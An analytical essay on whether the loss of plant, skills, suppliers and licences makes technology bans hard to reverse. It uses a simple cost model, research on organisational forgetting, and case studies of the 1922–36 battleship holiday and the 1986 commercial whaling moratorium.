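# Does the loss of industrial capacity and expertise make technology bans last?

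## How lost capacity could hold a ban in place

Governments can legally reverse almost any technology ban by repealing a statute or withdrawing from a treaty, yet many bans last for decades. One explanation is that industrial capacity is lost under a ban, as owners scrap their plants, workers retire, and suppliers close or turn to other products. A government that later wants the technology back then has to spend more and wait longer than it would have when the ban began.

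If this is right, a ban needs strong political support only for the years it takes the industry to fall apart. After that, the lack of an industry helps keep the ban in place. Whether this is right matters to anyone who proposes a long halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, although the chips and much of the knowledge would still have permitted uses during such a halt.

### Decay and deterrence

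The explanation combines a claim about industry with a claim about governments. The first is that unused capacity decays. Capacity means the facilities, equipment, trained people, suppliers, licences and licensing bodies that a country needs to make or use a technology. Atrophy is the loss of capacity through disuse, scrapping, retirement or closure.

The political claim is that atrophy changes what a government decides. It could do so by raising the cost of reversal, which is the money needed to bring a banned technology back into use, or by lengthening the restart time, which is the time between the decision to resume and the technology working again at useful scale. Where both claims hold, atrophy acts as a ratchet, meaning that the ban gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts.

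Showing that an industry decays under a ban is much easier than showing that the decay makes the ban last. A closed factory rusts whether or not anyone would have reopened it. Lost capacity can explain why a ban lasted only if the government would have lifted it at the original cost of restarting the industry but declined to once that cost had risen.

Delay can deter even a government with plenty of money. A plant that opens in ten years won't relieve a shortage feared next winter, and the ministers who pay for a restart will often have left office before the plant produces anything.

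### How plant, people, suppliers and licences decay

Industrial plant deteriorates slowly through corrosion and missed maintenance, but demolition destroys it quickly. An idle site earns nothing and costs money to guard and insure, so its owner has a strong reason to sell the machines and clear the ground. An owner who expects the ban to end soon may keep the site in working order instead, so a moratorium with a review date may preserve plant that would be lost under a permanent ban.

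The main difficulty with people is tacit knowledge, the skill that they learn by practice and from each other and cannot fully write down. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) draws on research into declining technologies to list the ways an organisation loses such knowledge. Staff retire or change careers, data go missing, and records disappear when the people who kept them die. The remaining experts can still train newcomers for some years, but once they have gone, their successors have to work out the methods again. This problem has long worried designers of nuclear weapons.

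Suppliers are usually not part of the banned industry, and the law may never mention them, but they stop receiving the industry's orders. Whether a supplier survives depends on its other customers, and a buyer may not learn that it has closed until the buyer tries to order again. One missing component can delay a restart even if everything else is ready.

During a ban, licences lapse and safety standards change, so an old design may no longer qualify. The licensing body also loses the staff who knew how to judge applications. Extra money helps less with licensing than with rebuilding industrial plant, because hearings and safety reviews take time however well funded they are. A government can pass a law to change the procedure and speed this up, though this would hurt it somewhat politically.

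This applies less to capacity that has other uses. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, an economic study of airliner production, contrasts a die that can shape only one part with a hand-held welder that can join any number of parts. Skills differ in the same way. Any workshop can employ a welder, but only one factory needs someone who knows the details of welding a particular assembly. Capacity is specialised if the plant or skill has no use outside the banned activity, and shared-use if permitted activities keep it in use. Shared-use capacity does not decay during a ban because other customers pay for its upkeep, including training new welders and replacing worn machines. Ritchie makes a similar point about disarmament, that a state with submarine reactors or a mature civil nuclear industry is better placed to rearm than a state with neither.

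### A simple cost model

A formula helps to show when this decay matters. It is this reference's own illustration, with no published study behind it, and nobody has fitted it to data:

cost of reversal = R(1 − s)(1 − e^(−dt))

R is the cost of rebuilding the whole capacity from nothing, s is the fraction of capacity in shared use, d is the yearly rate at which the specialised remainder decays, and t is the number of years that remainder has stood idle. The share of specialised capacity that survives after t years is e^(−dt), so 1 − e^(−dt) is the share that would need rebuilding.

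Suppose R is $10 billion and d is 0.1, so specialised capacity shrinks by roughly a tenth each year. The table compares an industry with little shared use to one with a lot.

| Years idle | Cost of reversal, s = 0.3 | Cost of reversal, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Suppose a government values getting the technology back at 5. If s is 0.3, the cost of a restart passes 5 after about 12.5 years, so the government would pay for one in year 10 but not in year 13. If s is 0.8, the cost never exceeds 2, so the government could profitably reverse the ban in any year.

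The shared-use fraction matters more than the speed of decay. Halving the decay rate d to 0.05 only postpones the break-even point to about 25 years, while raising the shared-use fraction s to 0.5 eliminates it, because the cost then approaches 5 without reaching it. The cost also rises more slowly over time. With s at 0.3, the first ten years of idleness add 4.4 and the next twenty add only 2.2, so most of the protection a ban can get from atrophy comes fairly early.

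The formula can understate or overstate how hard it is to restart a real industry. It adds up losses as if they were independent, but a plant without suppliers is worth little, and the restart time depends on whichever part takes longest to replace. It also holds R fixed, although progress elsewhere may make rebuilding cheaper than the original construction. In some fields, unused potential builds up during a pause and allows fast catch-up afterwards (an overhang). The formula also doesn't provide the value of d, which has to be measured.

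### Measurements of forgetting

The best measurements of lost capacity concern people. Organisational forgetting is economists' term for the productivity an organisation loses when it makes less of something or stops making it. Research on it grew out of the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft makers needed about 20 per cent less labour and material per plane each time their cumulative output doubled. The traditional curve counts every past unit equally, including those made by workers who left long ago.

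Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in 1990, in a study of the American yards that built Liberty ships, the mass-produced cargo vessels of the Second World War. In their model a producer's experience grows with each month's output and shrinks by a fixed proportion each month:

E(t) = δE(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E is experience, q is the number of units made in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ equals 1, the producer forgets nothing and the equation reduces to the ordinary learning curve. Economists estimate δ by finding the value that best fits recorded productivity.

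Yards building Liberty ships lost an estimated 15 to 25 per cent of their experience a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut that relays figures from a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience after a year.

That estimate has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, assembled new data from primary sources in the US National Archives, which let him control for changes in the mix of products and try other forms of the learning curve. He found rates of forgetting far below the earlier ones and concluded that they "may well be zero". According to the blog post, his figure was 3 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave a yard with roughly half to two thirds of its experience after a year. That figure is second-hand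 and deserves some caution, but even that is far below 15 to 25 per cent.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) had already cast doubt on the evidence for learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, Thompson found that output per worker rose as capital increased and quality declined, with quality measured by the probability that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. More machinery and lower standards raise output per worker even if nobody learns anything. Mistaking that increase for learning also distorts estimates of forgetting, because economists infer forgetting from the gap between the learning curve and a yard's actual output per worker.

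Benkard had data better suited to the question. Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for individual TriStars, a wide-body airliner of which it built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Orders varied so much that yearly output ranged from 4 planes to 42. The first plane took about six times as many hours as the 112th, which took 226,000. The hours per plane then rose again, which a pure learning curve cannot explain. When Benkard allowed for experience being lost over time, the unexplained variation in the data (the sum of squared errors) fell from 12.9 to 2.9. Because productivity can influence prices and output, he used external factors such as world GDP and the price of oil to isolate the effect of experience. He estimated δ at 0.96 a month, which means that 61 per cent of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end.

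Some apparent forgetting comes from a change of product. In the late 1970s Lockheed introduced a TriStar with a shorter fuselage, and Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of experience carried over between the versions. The first of the new planes needed about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old type would have. Leaving this difference out of the model lowers the estimate of δ to 0.952 and so overstates forgetting. Thompson's control for product mix guards against the same mistake in the shipyards.

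The 70 per cent figure comes from sister aircraft built by the same workforce in the same plants, and Benkard treats it as an upper limit on what would carry over between different aircraft programmes. A permitted activity may therefore preserve less of a banned industry's skill than the similarity between the two suggests.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski later argued that Benkard had overstated the role of forgetting. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), they had detailed costs for the MD-80, an airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked as economists. They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the model. They included grounded aircraft because airlines sometimes demand spare parts from unfinished planes. These factors closely tracked the rise in MD-80 costs without any forgetting. For the TriStar, they had to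 use a proxy for shortages, but the apparent role of forgetting shrank there too. They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal.

Strikes are weak evidence about bans. Supervisors and managers keep working through a strike and even take places on the production line, so the people who hold the organisation's knowledge stay, whereas under a ban they leave. Benkard also tested the 1977 strike at Lockheed as an explanation and found that it accounted for very little. The parts shortages are a more serious objection, and without Lockheed's own records it is hard to say how much of the 4 per cent monthly loss they explain.

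Some of the spread in the estimates probably reflects real differences between industries. Watkins, in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, looked for depreciation in data on land-based weapon systems and could not confirm it. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. By the time he wrote, economists had found it in aircraft manufacturing, shipbuilding and service franchises. These industries are labour-intensive and have high turnover, and learning in them seems to happen mostly in individual workers. Aircraft makers also had an unusual union contract that let senior workers move into vacancies and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One opening could lead to as many as ten job changes, and each person who moved had to learn new work.

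These studies all follow producers through slowdowns and interruptions. None covers a production line that stayed shut for a decade, so any figure for a ban is an extrapolation. On Benkard's estimates, stopping production for a year would raise the labour needed per plane by about 36 per cent. At worst, a producer that forgets everything returns to the start of its learning curve. For the TriStar that meant six times the labour of the best plane, and Lockheed had worked its way down from there by its fifth year of production. Starting over is expensive, but it would hardly stop a government that badly wanted the product. Lockheed did, however, start with experienced aircraft workers and a network of subcontractors, which a country reviving a dead industry might lack. Lost skill on the production line still looks too weak to hold a ban in place by itself. If lost capacity does make bans last,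 much of the effect must come from the loss of plant, suppliers and licences, or of the people who could have taught the next workforce.

### Degrees of irreversibility, and the will to reverse

Specialists in nuclear disarmament have thought harder than most about what would make a ban last. In a 2011 study for the Swiss government, David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo of the British non-governmental organisation VERTIC proposed a spectrum of irreversibility, ordered by the cost and difficulty of rearming. As Ritchie describes it, a state at the lower end has dismantled all its nuclear explosives but kept everything else, including the warhead components. A state at the upper end has given up the weapons and every means of producing them. Treaty texts fall at different points on this spectrum. A model convention that Malaysia and Costa Rica submitted to the United Nations in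 2007 would mainly require states to disable warheads and their components, while the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires them to eliminate or irreversibly convert all their weapons facilities.

Ritchie would extend the spectrum upwards to include limiting or removing civil reactors and fuel plants. In the cost model, most of the spectrum concerns how much specialised capacity is gone, and his extension concerns s. He claims that these measures would make disarmament harder to reverse, not that disarmament requires them.

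Ritchie takes a related distinction, between weak and strong decline, from the researcher Zahar Koretsky. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology, but its materials, skills and institutions remain, and reversal can be straightforward. In strong decline, these elements have been lost or have become so disconnected that nobody can easily reconnect them. Moving from weak to strong decline takes time because some knowledge and equipment tend to survive for years after a shutdown. This slow loss fits poorly with the very fast forgetting reported in the first Liberty ship study.

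Even a severe loss of capacity and expertise does not guarantee that a ban will last. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state determined to rebuild nuclear weapons, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, would probably succeed. Since "total" irreversibility is out of reach, a disarmament process can aim for "adequate" irreversibility, which makes a return harder.

Ritchie also separates a state's capacity to reverse a ban from its intent to do so. Capacity is the resources, materials, expertise and infrastructure needed. Intent is the political will, which depends on what people in that society take the technology to mean. Intent can hold a ban in place even when no capacity has been lost. Ritchie mentions slavery as a practice so stigmatised that it is hard to imagine Britain making it legitimate again, and its illegality there plainly doesn't depend on a shortage of equipment or skill.

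But capacity and intent are connected. Ritchie argues that large technical systems last because a coalition of firms, officials, scientists and politicians has an interest in keeping them going. An industry that has disappeared has no employees or shareholders, and few officials owe their careers to it. Besides affecting the price, atrophy may therefore remove the people who would have campaigned for the technology's return.

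### The demand test

This makes the ratchet hard to observe. If a ban has lasted forty years and the industry has collapsed, the lost capacity may have deterred successive governments from lifting the ban, or none of them may have wanted the technology in the first place. The record would look the same either way. Lack of demand explains such a ban as well as lost capacity does, and more simply.

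In the cost model, atrophy can decide whether a ban lasts only if the technology's return is worth more than 0 to the government and less than R(1 − s), the most that reversal can ever cost (7 in the worked example). If the return is worth nothing, the ban lasts at any cost of reversal. If it is worth more than R(1 − s), the government will pay, however long the ban has run. The ratchet can therefore be seen only where someone wants the technology back.

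A case can therefore test the ratchet only if a government, a company or some other party tried to end the ban, or seriously considered it, while the capacity was decaying. The ratchet was at work if that party, once it knew the cost and the restart time, gave up or waited for years because the plant or the people were gone. A quick and cheap return counts against the ratchet. So does a slow and costly return that went ahead anyway, although the lost capacity did delay it. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, since a politician who dislikes a technology on other grounds may say that reviving it would cost too much.

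If the loss of industrial capacity has eliminated the lobby for a technology, demand will be missing partly for that reason, and anyone applying the test will wrongly conclude that the ban lasted because of indifference. The best check is to look at users as well as producers. Navies, electricity customers and armies outlive the firms that supplied them, so they could have asked for the product if they still wanted it.

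## Battleships after the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The interwar limits on battleships easily pass the demand test, because the navies that had accepted them wanted new battleships again within about a dozen years. By then, much of the industry that made the armour and heavy guns had gone.

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty in February 1922. As Corker sets out in *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, the treaty fixed the sizes of their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, capped new ships at 35,000 tons and stopped new construction for ten years. Britain could still build two ships, Nelson and Rodney. In 1930 a conference in London extended these terms to 1936, according to *British Naval Policy*, a history published by GlobalSecurity. The limits on numbers then lapsed because Japan had denounced the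 treaty. A 1936 treaty, which Japan did not sign, limited only the size of ships and their guns.

The battleship holiday was a moratorium on construction with a set end date. Navies kept most of their newer battleships in service and continued to order cruisers, so the holiday threatened the skills needed to build battleships much more than the skills needed to operate them.

### Armour, guns and slipways during the holiday

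Armour plate was the most specialised part of the ship. William Hichens, chairman of the armour maker and shipbuilder Cammell Laird, told shareholders in 1920 that the firm's armour equipment was useless for anything else. At the end of 1918 five British firms could make 60,000 tons a year. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Michael Postan's official history of British war production, says that after the Washington treaty three firms were left, with a capacity of about 3,500 tons. Hornby (1958) says in *Factories and Plant*, a later volume in the same series, that the Admiralty paid three firms to retain 18,000 tons of capacity. Postan also mentions 18,000 tons, but as new capacity that the Admiralty subsidised after 1931. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though Hornby adds that the surviving plant proved unable to make even 18,000 tons. Britain had lost at least 70 per cent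 of its wartime capacity on Hornby's account, and 94 per cent on Postan's.

Orders fell even further. Before the war Cammell Laird considered its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year. By 1929 they had perhaps a couple of hundred tons. Mergers also reduced the number of armour makers. Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth, the two largest arms firms, combined their armaments businesses in 1927, and in 1929 they and Cammell Laird combined their steelworks in the English Steel Corporation. John Brown's steelworks merged with those of its neighbour Thomas Firth in 1930.

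Heavy guns and their mountings, the machinery that carries and aims them, had no civilian buyers. Coventry Ordnance Works, which had supplied both, went out of business at the end of the First World War. The Admiralty gave Vickers-Armstrongs, the merged firm, a monopoly of heavy mountings so that it would keep the plant, but Postan reports that there were too few orders to keep enough skilled gunmakers together. The shortage appeared early, and Hornby blames it for delays to Nelson and Rodney, which took more than four and a half years to build.

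Slipways and shipyard workers could also be used to build merchant ships. British yards launched 1.9 million tons of merchant ships in 1913, and in 1930 merchant building was still more than half of its 1920 peak. Naval work used less than a quarter of its pre-war capacity on average until 1934. Merchant work protected the yards only until merchant orders also collapsed after 1930.

Most of the yards' equipment survived because, as Hornby notes, nobody had another use for the yard space. By contrast, firms often needed the floor space in armament factories and sold redundant plant to clear it. A wartime survey found the major naval yards in generally good order, but much of the plant at some twenty smaller ones was more than fifty years old.

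### What the Admiralty paid

The Admiralty expected the battleship-building holiday to end and tried to preserve a core of the industry until then. It signed an agreement with the armour makers in 1925, and they renewed it every year into the 1930s. The firms promised to keep enough plant and skilled staff to produce a minimum tonnage, and the Admiralty promised to buy armour only from them. Corker gives the subsidies for 1925 as £41,365 for Cammell Laird, £49,078 for John Brown and £86,000 each for Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth, about £262,000 in all.

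Ministers described the arrangement more modestly. A member of Parliament pointed out that one of the country's five armour plants could supply every cruiser the treaty allowed, and the First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman, confirmed that he had taken steps to keep all five until 1931 (Hansard, 9 November 1926). He later explained that the inducement was a share of the orders, at prices that reflected the high cost of small quantities (Hansard, 17 November 1926). He also insisted that the Admiralty was paying only for armour it had ordered (Hansard, 30 March 1927). But an official answer listed £89,997 paid in the previous financial year just to maintain productive capacity (Hansard, 15 November 1929).

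The makers of armour-piercing shells got a similar deal. Hadfields, whose shell plant had cost about £500,000, asked in 1919 for £50,000 a year or enough orders to keep a fifth of the plant busy. In 1922 the Admiralty promised Hadfields five eighths of its future orders and Thomas Firth the rest. In return, both firms had to keep their plant and trained staff.

The armour subsidies were small compared with the cost of the ships. At the 1925 rate, ten years of subsidies would have come to £2.6 million. In October 1936 the government spent £6 million on armour for two battleships, according to the press report *New Battleships*.

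### The slump and peacetime budgets

The British arms industry began shrinking before the 1922 treaty. When the First World War ended, the government cancelled orders for guns, shells and ships, and in August 1919 it told the armed services to plan their budgets assuming no war for ten years. By 1920 John Brown had no further use for its armour department. Hornby lists several causes of the decline besides the limits on Britain's forces, including large stocks of surplus weapons, a lack of foreign orders, export controls and the general depression in heavy industry.

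The treaty still deprived armour makers of orders. In October 1921 the British government ordered armour for four battlecruisers, fast capital ships of about 45,000 tons each. John Brown's share was 9,700 tons, enough to keep its plant busy for two years. The government suspended the orders the next month, as the Washington conference met, and later cancelled them. Cammell Laird then abandoned a £250,000 modernisation of its armour department.

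Without the treaty, those ships would probably have kept the armour makers in work into 1923 or 1924. It is much less clear whether a government cutting its spending would have ordered enough after that to keep plants built for a world war busy. The treaty probably deepened a contraction that was coming anyway, so battleships are weaker evidence that bans destroy capacity. This matters less for whether lost capacity keeps a ban in force, because a government that wants to build again lacks the same plants whatever the reason they closed.

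### What held up the new battleships

Britain struggled to supply the armour ordered in October 1936 for the first two ships of the King George V class. Postan records that about 22,000 tons of armour were expected to be needed in 1936, rising to 42,000 in 1939, while Hornby puts the 1939 figure at almost 60,000. The Admiralty paid to extend the armour plants in 1936 and again in 1938. It also bought more than 12,500 tons from Czechoslovakia, which the naval treaties did not bind, and had received 10,000 tons of it when war broke out. In *Planning and Profits*, a history of naval arms manufacture, Miller counts armour plate and large guns among the severe bottlenecks of 1937.

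Capacity recovered fairly quickly once the money arrived. By Postan's account, the capacity available in mid-1938 could have been raised in wartime to about 62,000 tons a year, slightly more than in 1918. Some of the plant approved in 1938 did not reach full operation until well into the war.

By then gun mountings were running even later than armour and had become the main problem. A heavy turret mounting took three years to make, and Britain had only half the capacity it needed. The Admiralty expected its yearly requirement for mountings of all sizes to rise from 5,325 tons in 1936 to over 11,000 by 1939. By the beginning of 1938 deliveries were at least three months late, and the Admiralty eventually had to reschedule its whole building programme around them. The shortages of armour and heavy guns then eased, partly because the ships were not yet ready for either.

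The chief cause was a shortage of skilled labour, although new designs and the priority given to anti-aircraft guns made things worse. Hornby writes that the art of making 14-inch and 16-inch guns "had almost been lost", and all three factories that took on the work struggled to restart it. By contrast, Woolwich Arsenal and Vickers had kept substantial capacity to make 6-inch guns, which were carried by cruisers that the treaties allowed. Postan found the supply of these guns adequate throughout early rearmament. The two kinds of gun came partly from the same factories, so the contrast is good evidence that permitted work preserves skill. The skill it preserves can be narrow, however, since Vickers had trouble making the larger guns despite its experience with 6-inch ones.

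Shared-use capacity could also be unavailable when the navy needed it, as happened with fire control gear, the instruments used to aim a ship's guns. The most suitable new suppliers included makers of accounting and tabulating machines. Their skills had not decayed, but they were busy with commercial work, and the government refused to interfere with exports. The Admiralty eventually raised the number of firms making the gear from four in 1936 to twenty-eight in 1939, with nine times the capacity, but the gear still became as serious a cause of delay as the mountings. The shipyards had a milder form of this problem. Their workforce grew from about 100,000 in 1935 to 140,000 in 1939, but other engineering firms kept hiring away the skilled men.

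King George V took almost four years to build, from January 1937 to the end of 1940, while Iron Duke, begun in 1912, had taken about 26 months. Lost capacity and expertise explain only part of the difference, because King George V was larger and more complicated, and its last fifteen months of construction were in wartime. Nelson and Rodney had taken longer than King George V, even though their builders started them only four years after the First World War.

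Some of the delay was a political choice. Until March 1938 military orders had no priority over civilian business, although Britain had over a million and a half unemployed. Miller (2015), in the doctoral thesis also called *Planning and Profits*, argues that warships cost more and took longer than necessary because the Cabinet was slow to act on advice about the bottlenecks. The thesis also describes how shipbuilders formed a cartel to fix warship prices in the 1920s, when orders were scarce, and kept it going during rearmament, making large profits until the Admiralty shut it down in 1941. Firms that band together to survive a ban can overcharge the government when it ends, a cost of reversal that the simple cost model leaves out.

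### Whether anyone kept to the limits for longer

Lost capacity made battleships slower and more expensive to build, but there is little evidence that it kept any government within the treaty limits for longer. Britain laid down King George V and a sister ship on 1 January 1937, the day after the building holiday expired. Japan's yards had also built no new battleships during the holiday, yet Japan caused the treaty system to collapse.

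If atrophy prolonged the limits, it most likely did so in 1930, when the powers extended the holiday on building battleships. But by then Britain had been paying for five years to have its armour plants ready for 1931. The Labour government that agreed to the extension also accepted a limit of 50 cruisers, against an Admiralty requirement of 70, even though British industry was still building cruisers. The government's wish for naval disarmament and an end to the rivalry with the United States is enough to explain both decisions.

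The best evidence that lost industrial capacity prolonged the treaties' effect comes from after the limits had lapsed. By then the Admiralty wanted a fleet that could face Germany and Japan at once, with 20 capital ships instead of 15. In the winter of 1937–38 it asked to build as many ships in 1938 as in 1937. The Chancellor of the Exchequer objected mainly to the cost, but he added that the plan exceeded industry's capacity and would hurt merchant shipbuilding. The Cabinet sided with him and capped naval spending at £410 million over three years. So lost capacity may have helped reduce the number of new battleships, though it did not stop Britain building them. Postan doubts even this. He thinks the industrial limits looked insuperable only because the government was not yet preparing for war, and that ministers overrode them once it was.

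The industry's supporters also kept pressing its case as it declined. Corker found that the Sheffield arms firms considered it unthinkable to leave the business. Most of their directors had been appointed before the war and expected the old trade to return, and Hichens used Cammell Laird's annual meetings to demand a government policy and subsidies. The Admiralty, the industry's customer, never stopped asking for ships.

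The holiday was a fairly mild test, since it lasted less than fifteen years and the Admiralty paid to slow the industry's decay. A longer ban without subsidies would have left less to revive. But if Postan's figures are right, Britain rebuilt its armour capacity from about 6 per cent of the wartime level, which must have cost nearly as much as starting from nothing. Since Britain was willing to spend that much, further decay would probably have delayed the new battleships without preventing them.

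## Commercial whaling after the 1986 moratorium

The moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted forty years and has no end date, unlike the battleship holiday, which lasted less than fifteen years and had an end date that firms could plan for. Most of the world's whaling industry has disappeared, but Norway, Iceland and Japan hunt whales commercially today. Most of the large defunct fleets had stopped hunting well before the moratorium began.

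### The fleets before the ban

*After Withdrawal from the IWC* (Holm 2019), a study of Japan's whaling towns, describes three branches of the Japanese industry before the ban. In pelagic whaling, a factory ship sailed to the Antarctic with several catcher boats, and the whales were cut up on board the factory ship. Large coastal whalers hunted the bigger species from vessels of more than 50 tons. Small coastal whalers took minke whales and other small species near the shore, mostly for local people to eat.

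Pelagic whaling needed the most specialised equipment. Its catcher boats depended entirely on the factory ship and returned to it only for fuel, water and mail, according to Whalers' Memory Bank's *The factory ship*. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics (1958), using reports from the whaling countries, counted 20 factory ships in the Antarctic in 1956–57. Ten years later it counted nine, and for 1969–70 it listed seven expeditions.

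| Season | Factory ships | Catchers | Owners of the factory ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–57 | 20 | 246 | Norway 9, Japan 5, Britain 3, Soviet Union 1, Netherlands 1, South Africa 1 |
| 1966–67 | 9 | 120 | Japan 4, Soviet Union 3, Norway 2 |
| 1969–70 | 7 | not given | Japan 3, Soviet Union 3, Norway 1 |

The catchers for 1956–57 include some that worked from three shore stations.

The fleets shrank because they were running out of whales. Whalers killed about 1.4 million whales in the Antarctic between the First World War and the end of the 1960s, and by the mid-1960s at most about 1,000 blue whales remained in the Southern Ocean. Norwegian owners sent their last large expedition there in 1966–67. Japan cut its Antarctic fleet from seven factory ships and 71 catchers to four factory ships and 44 catchers in two years. The United States gave up whaling in 1971. The moratorium cannot explain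 the loss of about two thirds of the factory ships of 1956–57, because they had left the Antarctic at least fifteen years before it.

The moratorium itself closed much less of the industry. In 1987 Japan dismantled its large coastal whaling, and the government compensated the fishing companies that owned it. Holm blames even that closure on overhunting and poor demand. The ban more clearly hurt the small coastal whalers. In Abashiri, a port in northern Japan, most of the remaining whalers quit in 1988 and either retired or switched to fishing or dolphin hunting.

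### A ban without an expiry date

Whaling nations founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to manage whale stocks. The IWC adopted the moratorium on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, the eight nations that still hunted whales strongly objected.

The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 pelagic and 1986 coastal seasons "and thereafter". The text only required the IWC to assess the effects by 1990 and consider setting new limits, although Holm calls this a five-year moratorium. In Hansard's *International whaling conference*, the British minister John MacGregor told Parliament that the zero limits were "of indefinite duration".

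Ending the ban therefore takes a new decision, which requires a three-quarters majority under the whaling convention. In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". *Another close call*, a report on that meeting, gives the required majority as two thirds, but 33 votes to 32 is far short of either. The voting rule has protected the moratorium even when a bare majority opposed it, and would have done so however many fleets had survived.

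The convention also lets a member opt out of a decision by objecting to it. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union all objected, and the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule to the International Convention* (1985) includes a Soviet request to record that the zero limits did not bind them. Japan later withdrew its objection under pressure from the United States. Holm dates the withdrawal to 1985, but Hansard (1986) records that the British prime minister still counted Japan among the objectors in July 1986, so the withdrawal probably came later. Japan's commercial hunt ended at the end of 1987.

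### How Norway and Iceland started again

Holm writes that Norway's objection allowed it to carry on whaling, but The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) dates Norway's return to commercial whaling to 1993. Both can be true if Norway paused without being legally required to. The pause can't have lasted more than about seven years. The hunt was under way again by 1995, and the International Whaling Commission (1995) noted in a resolution that Norway had authorised it in both 1994 and 1995.

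Norway had little to rebuild after its seven-year pause in commercial whaling. Its whalers are fishermen who hunt minke whales from their fishing boats. Fishing kept the boats in repair and the crews at sea during the pause, which makes most of this capacity shared-use. Harpooning and cutting up whales are more specialised skills, but most people with them would still have been of working age when whaling resumed.

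Iceland's whalers hunt fin whales, the second-largest animals on Earth, and need purpose-built catchers and a station on land. Iceland left the IWC in protest after the 1991 meeting rejected a new way of setting catch limits. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006, twenty years after the moratorium took effect, using catchers that had been laid up in the meantime. A laid-up boat takes little space and needs no workforce, so its owner can wait much longer than the owner of an armour works.

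Whaling boats can return to work quickly after a short pause. Iceland's whalers cancelled their hunts in 2024 and 2025, although they had a licence for at least part of that time. They did so partly because demand had fallen and whaling was not profitable enough, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). Two catchers left port on 19 June 2026 and had killed two fin whales within about two days.

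The season ended on 20 September with 93 fin whales caught out of a quota of 150, as Skessuhorn's *Hvalveiðum sumarsins er lokið* (2026) reports. Bad weather had kept the boats in port for 25 of the season's 94 days. The licence also reserved 34 of the whales for waters east of Iceland, too far from the whaling station to be practical, so the usable quota was 116. The crews removed the guns, harpoons and explosives and tied up the boats in Reykjavik.

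Iceland's whalers may have had their last season. The government has a majority in parliament and plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently. Kristján Loftsson, who runs the whaling company Hvalur, told Gronholt-Pedersen (2026), in *Iceland's Last Whaling Company Shrugs Off Threat Of Permanent Ban*, that earlier bills had all failed. Hvalur still has two catcher boats and about 150 seasonal workers. Public opinion gives the company some reason for hope, since 41 per cent of Icelanders oppose whaling and a third support it. As long as Loftsson believes the ban will fail or be reversed, he has a reason to keep the boats.

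### What research whaling preserved in Japan

Japan went more than thirty years without a commercial hunt for the species that the moratorium covers, but its factory ship was never idle for long. Japan at first expected the IWC to lift the moratorium in 1990, and Holm writes that the country wanted to preserve what remained of its industry so that it could restart as soon as that happened. The whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of protected whales for scientific research, and in 1987 Japan used this provision to turn its old pelagic fleet into a research fleet.

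A new company, Kyodo Senpaku, ran the fleet for the Institute of Cetacean Research, a semi-private body with ties to the government's Fisheries Agency. The company had about 200 employees, three catchers and one factory ship. The whalers froze the meat, which was sold in Japan, as the IWC's rules allowed. Research whaling therefore kept the ships in use, the gunners and flensers shooting and cutting up whales, and the wholesalers and restaurants supplied with meat.

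The coastal whalers had a harder time. They could still hunt Baird's beaked whales and pilot whales, which the moratorium did not cover, but they had to stop hunting minke whales, their main catch at about 300 a year. The IWC repeatedly refused Japan's requests for an emergency quota. In 2002, after the coastal companies had gone about fourteen years without hunting minke whales, the research institute hired their boats and crews to catch 100 a year.

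The evidence that research whaling was meant to preserve the industry is strongest for this coastal programme. Holm describes it as a direct consequence of the refused quotas. After interviewing the head of Gaibo Hogei, one of the coastal companies, he concludes that it was never more than a temporary way to keep such firms in business. The purpose of the Antarctic hunt is less certain. Officially, it was to collect data on whale stocks that would persuade the IWC to lift the moratorium. Critics called it commercial whaling under another name, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that it did not fully meet the requirements for scientific whaling. That ruling casts doubt on the official purpose but does not establish another. A wish to sell meat would explain the hunt about as well as a wish to keep the fleet ready, and in either case the hunt would have preserved the same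 ships and crews.

Coastal whaling survived in Japan, but only about 40 coastal whalers were left when the country announced in December 2018 that it would leave the IWC. Many were past retirement age, and their equipment was old. Taiji, a town where more than a thousand whalers had worked in the early nineteenth century, had one boat and a crew of six. Two companies in Abashiri had spent years without a crew or a vessel and relied on whalers from other towns to catch a few whales a year. A former whaler there told Holm that he could not see how whaling could resume without equipment, boats or young people willing to do the work.

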